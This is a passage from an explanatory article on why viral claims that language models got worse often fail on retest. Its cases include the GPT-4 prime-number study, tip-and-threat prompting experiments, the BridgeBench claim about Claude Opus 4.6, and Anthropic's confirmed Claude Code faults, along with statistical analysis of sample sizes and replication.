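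Even a perfect replication would have covered only one task, writing a machine learning program without libraries. To test the winter theory, someone would have to try many tasks and all twelve months, and check whether the shorter programs were also less complete. The original test cost about $28, according to Ximalaya, so a larger one was affordable.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm that GPT-4 was getting worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that the researchers asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

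In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They then tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The June version's usual guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the original test included only primes.

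Narayanan and Kapoor found the bias by asking questions with a different correct answer. A gap of 95 points on 500 questions is far too large to be luck, and asking each of the original questions a hundred times would have measured the bias more precisely without exposing it.

For the revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which still looks like a serious decline. But they drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model can identify these as composite without dividing. The table compares three simple rules with the two versions of GPT-4.

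| Way of answering | Primes only | Primes and composites without small factors | Primes and random composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Composite" after an even digit or a 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 50% | 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 50% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | about 50% | 51.1% |

The March version scored within a few points of the last-digit rule on all three sets, but this doesn't prove that it used the rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers, judged the logic mostly sound and found seven of the conclusions correct. In another answer, though, the model wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, when it is 3 × 1,441. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model often listed the possible factors and skipped to a conclusion without dividing by any of them. Neither version of the test distinguishes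 a model that does the arithmetic badly from one that uses only the last digit.

Narayanan and Kapoor did reproduce one of the study's findings. Chen and colleagues had told the model to think step by step, but the June version did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

The same thing happened on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. A user whose prompts relied on written-out working did get a worse product in June.

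Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, they said they had found no evidence that capability was lost, but that behaviour had changed and called for slightly different prompts (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). The study's programming result also fits this description. The June version put extra text around its programs, so they no longer ran directly, and the researchers counted them as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

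### Tips and threats

Another popular belief is that a chatbot works harder if the user promises it money or threatens it. A commenter on Hacker News traced the tipping advice to a social media post in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer code after the promise of a tip. Max Woolf tested the idea on the blog minimaxir in February 2024, using stories that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. He called the results inconclusive. The commenter objected that Woolf had tested a different model on a different kind of task.

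The largest retest is *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which is Prompting Science Report 3 from the Wharton business school. It tested five models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. It compared a plain prompt with eight others, which included offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars and threats to kick a puppy or report the model to HR. Each model answered every question 25 times with every prompt, for a total of 4,950 runs per prompt and model on GPQA.

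The researchers found no general benefit from the prompts. They compared eight prompts with the plain prompt on five models and two benchmarks, and 15 of the 80 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four. But 14 of the 15 involved Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in some of these the model did worse than with the plain prompt. One prompt was an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question.

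The biggest gain from any prompt was close to 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt included a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would get a billion dollars for a good job. It also included instructions to complete the task fully and make no extra changes, so the story may not have caused the gain. Someone who had tried only this prompt on this model could honestly have reported that bribing a model improves its answers.

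Meincke and colleagues also report swings on single questions as large as a 36-point gain and a 35-point drop. These are weaker evidence than the 61-point swing in their first report, because they ran each version 25 times instead of 100. With 25 runs and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard deviation of 14 points. A 36-point swing is about 2.5 standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large about once in 90 comparisons. They made thousands of such comparisons, so luck may account for most of the swings.

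The report is good evidence against a general effect on difficult multiple-choice questions, because its tests could usually have detected an average change of about 4 points. It did not test the original claim about the length of GPT-4 Turbo's code. That claim may well have been true of that model and task.

### BridgeBench and the faults in Claude Code

In April 2026, the company BridgeMind posted that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Opus 4.6. The model's accuracy on the hallucination test in BridgeMind's BridgeBench benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, which moved it from second place to tenth.

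Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports a check by the computer scientist Paul Calcraft. BridgeMind's first score came from six tasks and its second from 30, and BridgeMind had not repeated any runs. On the six tasks in both tests, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented detail. Okoth doesn't explain why Calcraft gives the first score on those six tasks as 87.6% and BridgeMind gives it as 83.3%. If the six tasks averaged 85.4% in the second test and all 30 averaged 68.3%, the 24 new tasks must have averaged about 64%, so they were harder.

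Even if the tasks had been the same, the samples would have been too small to show a difference in pass rates. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value above 0.6 for five passes out of six compared with 20 or 21 out of 30.

Calcraft's check does not show that Claude was working normally, because six tasks with one run each can't detect a moderate decline. On April 23, ten days after Okoth's article, Anthropic confirmed the three product changes that had made Claude Code worse: the lower default reasoning effort, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and the 25-word limit. People who had dismissed all the complaints because the BridgeBench comparison was bad were therefore wrong. A test that uninformative should not have changed how suspicious they were.

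The dates make it even less likely that the BridgeBench result detected these faults. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, fixed the bug on April 10 and introduced the word limit on April 16. BridgeMind probably ran its first test while Claude Code still had the first two faults, and its second a week later, shortly before April 13, when both had been fixed and the word limit had not yet been introduced. The score should therefore have risen if BridgeMind used an up-to-date Claude Code, and if it used the API, none of the three changes applied.

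According to Anthropic, the faults were hard to confirm because each affected different users at different times, and the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. The company's own tests did not initially reproduce the problem. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most staff sessions. The word limit passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

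A drop of that size is nearly impossible for an individual user to measure. Detecting a fall in success rate from 87% to 84% with 80% power takes about 2,200 runs before the change and another 2,200 after it. Users could notice the bug more easily because it had visible symptoms, such as repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because people sent in specific, reproducible examples.

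Some users also backed their complaints with counts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. Okoth, apparently describing the same audit, writes that the number of files Claude read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. According to InfoQ, the symptoms closely match the three faults.

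The dates don't match so well, because Okoth says the depth of reasoning had already dropped by about 67% in late February, before the first of the three changes, on March 4. If so, something else must have contributed. Okoth mentions a feature that lets the model adjust how much it reasons. The tasks may also have changed, since an audit of past sessions, unlike a benchmark, doesn't hold them fixed.

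Other figures from that month are less useful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Nolan offers this as a sign that the faults had affected code quality, but the tests compared three different models and found almost equal rates.

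### Other complaints that companies confirmed

Anthropic had also confirmed such complaints before April 2026. Willison (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025, after the company updated the software that runs the model. Willison thought this notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Less than two weeks later, Willison reported that Anthropic had fixed two more bugs. One had affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

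In January 2026, a daily test by the website MarginLab, which ran Claude Code on 50 programming tasks, seemed to detect a decline as it happened. A user reported that accuracy had fallen by about 4% over the previous month, a statistically significant change. On Hacker News, a member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28.

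That fault was real, but it can't explain the monthly figure. To lower a 30-day average by 4 points, a two-day fault would have to cut accuracy by about 60 points on each of those days. The daily results were too noisy to help, since MarginLab counted a one-day change as significant only if it reached 14 points. A co-creator of the SWE-bench benchmark recommended using 300 tasks and averaging five to ten runs of the whole set each day. That would reduce the noise in a daily score to between a fifth and an eighth of its size, at 30 to 60 times the cost.

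In all these cases the company found the cause, because only it could see what it had changed. Outside tests and complaints could at most show that something was wrong.

### How often claims survive

Nobody seems to have counted how many viral claims about language models hold up. In Opper's car wash data, 24% of the possible contrasts showed no significant lead after ten repeats, but that figure comes from a single question.

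The closest thing to a systematic count covers published research. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five claims about how prompts affect reasoning. They used six models, now outdated, and 750 questions they had checked by hand.

| Claim | Result of the retest |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy | No average change |
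| Giving the model an expert role helps | 1% better, not significant |
| Models do worse for users who seem uneducated | No significant difference |
| Emotional phrases help | 1% better, not significant |
| Repeating the question helps | Significant for two Llama 3 models only |

By this count, one claim in five survived, and only in part. Six models and 750 questions gave 4,500 answers per prompt, enough to rule out big effects. But the retests used newer models and different questions, so a failure doesn't mean the original result was false. The step-by-step instruction is the clearest example. The original study reported an average improvement of about 36%, but by 2024 many models reasoned step by step without being told to. The instruction may have stopped working because developers had made it unnecessary.

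The claim about emotional phrases had a different weakness. The advertised relative improvement of 115% came from choosing the best of 11 phrases. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all the phrases in the original data and got 2.58%. A retest was hardly needed to show that the headline figure was wrong, because the original data already contradicted it.

A list of famous cases doesn't show how often viral claims are false, because people choose which claims to retest and which retests to share. Suppose 20% of viral claims are false, and people are five times as likely to retest a false claim as a true one, since false claims tend to look suspicious. Then 56% of the retested claims will be false. A much lower true rate could produce the same 56% if sceptics were better at choosing which claims to retest.

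Some claims that fail a retest are true. If every claim were true and every retest had the 56% power of the first December retest, 44% of the retests would show no significant effect. Anthropic's own tests missed real faults in Claude Code. To estimate how often viral claims are true, someone would have to collect them as they appear, pick some at random, and retest each with enough runs to detect the claimed effect.

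### Sorting the failures by cause

The cases do show how claims fail, and which kind of retest exposes each fault.

| Cause | Example | Retest that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Sonar's one pass on the car wash question | The same prompt, many more times |
| Wording | The best of 11 emotional phrases | Other phrases, and an average over all of them |
| Choice or change of items | Prime numbers, BridgeBench | The same items both times, with varied correct answers |
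| Changed product | Claude Code in March and April 2026 | The same prompts under each version and setting |

Some cases belong in more than one row. The BridgeBench drop came mostly from the new tasks, and a single lucky or unlucky run could explain the rest. The primes test combined one-sided questions with a real change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction. The December claim doesn't fit in any row yet. Lynch's result was too strong to be chance, but nobody has shown whether the prompt, the servers or the month produced it.

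A change to the product is the hardest cause to check afterwards because the old version may no longer exist. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 only because OpenAI still offered both through its API. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the company kept such snapshots for only a few months. Consumer apps usually don't offer old versions, and old answers are useful for comparison only if the user also saved the prompts and settings.
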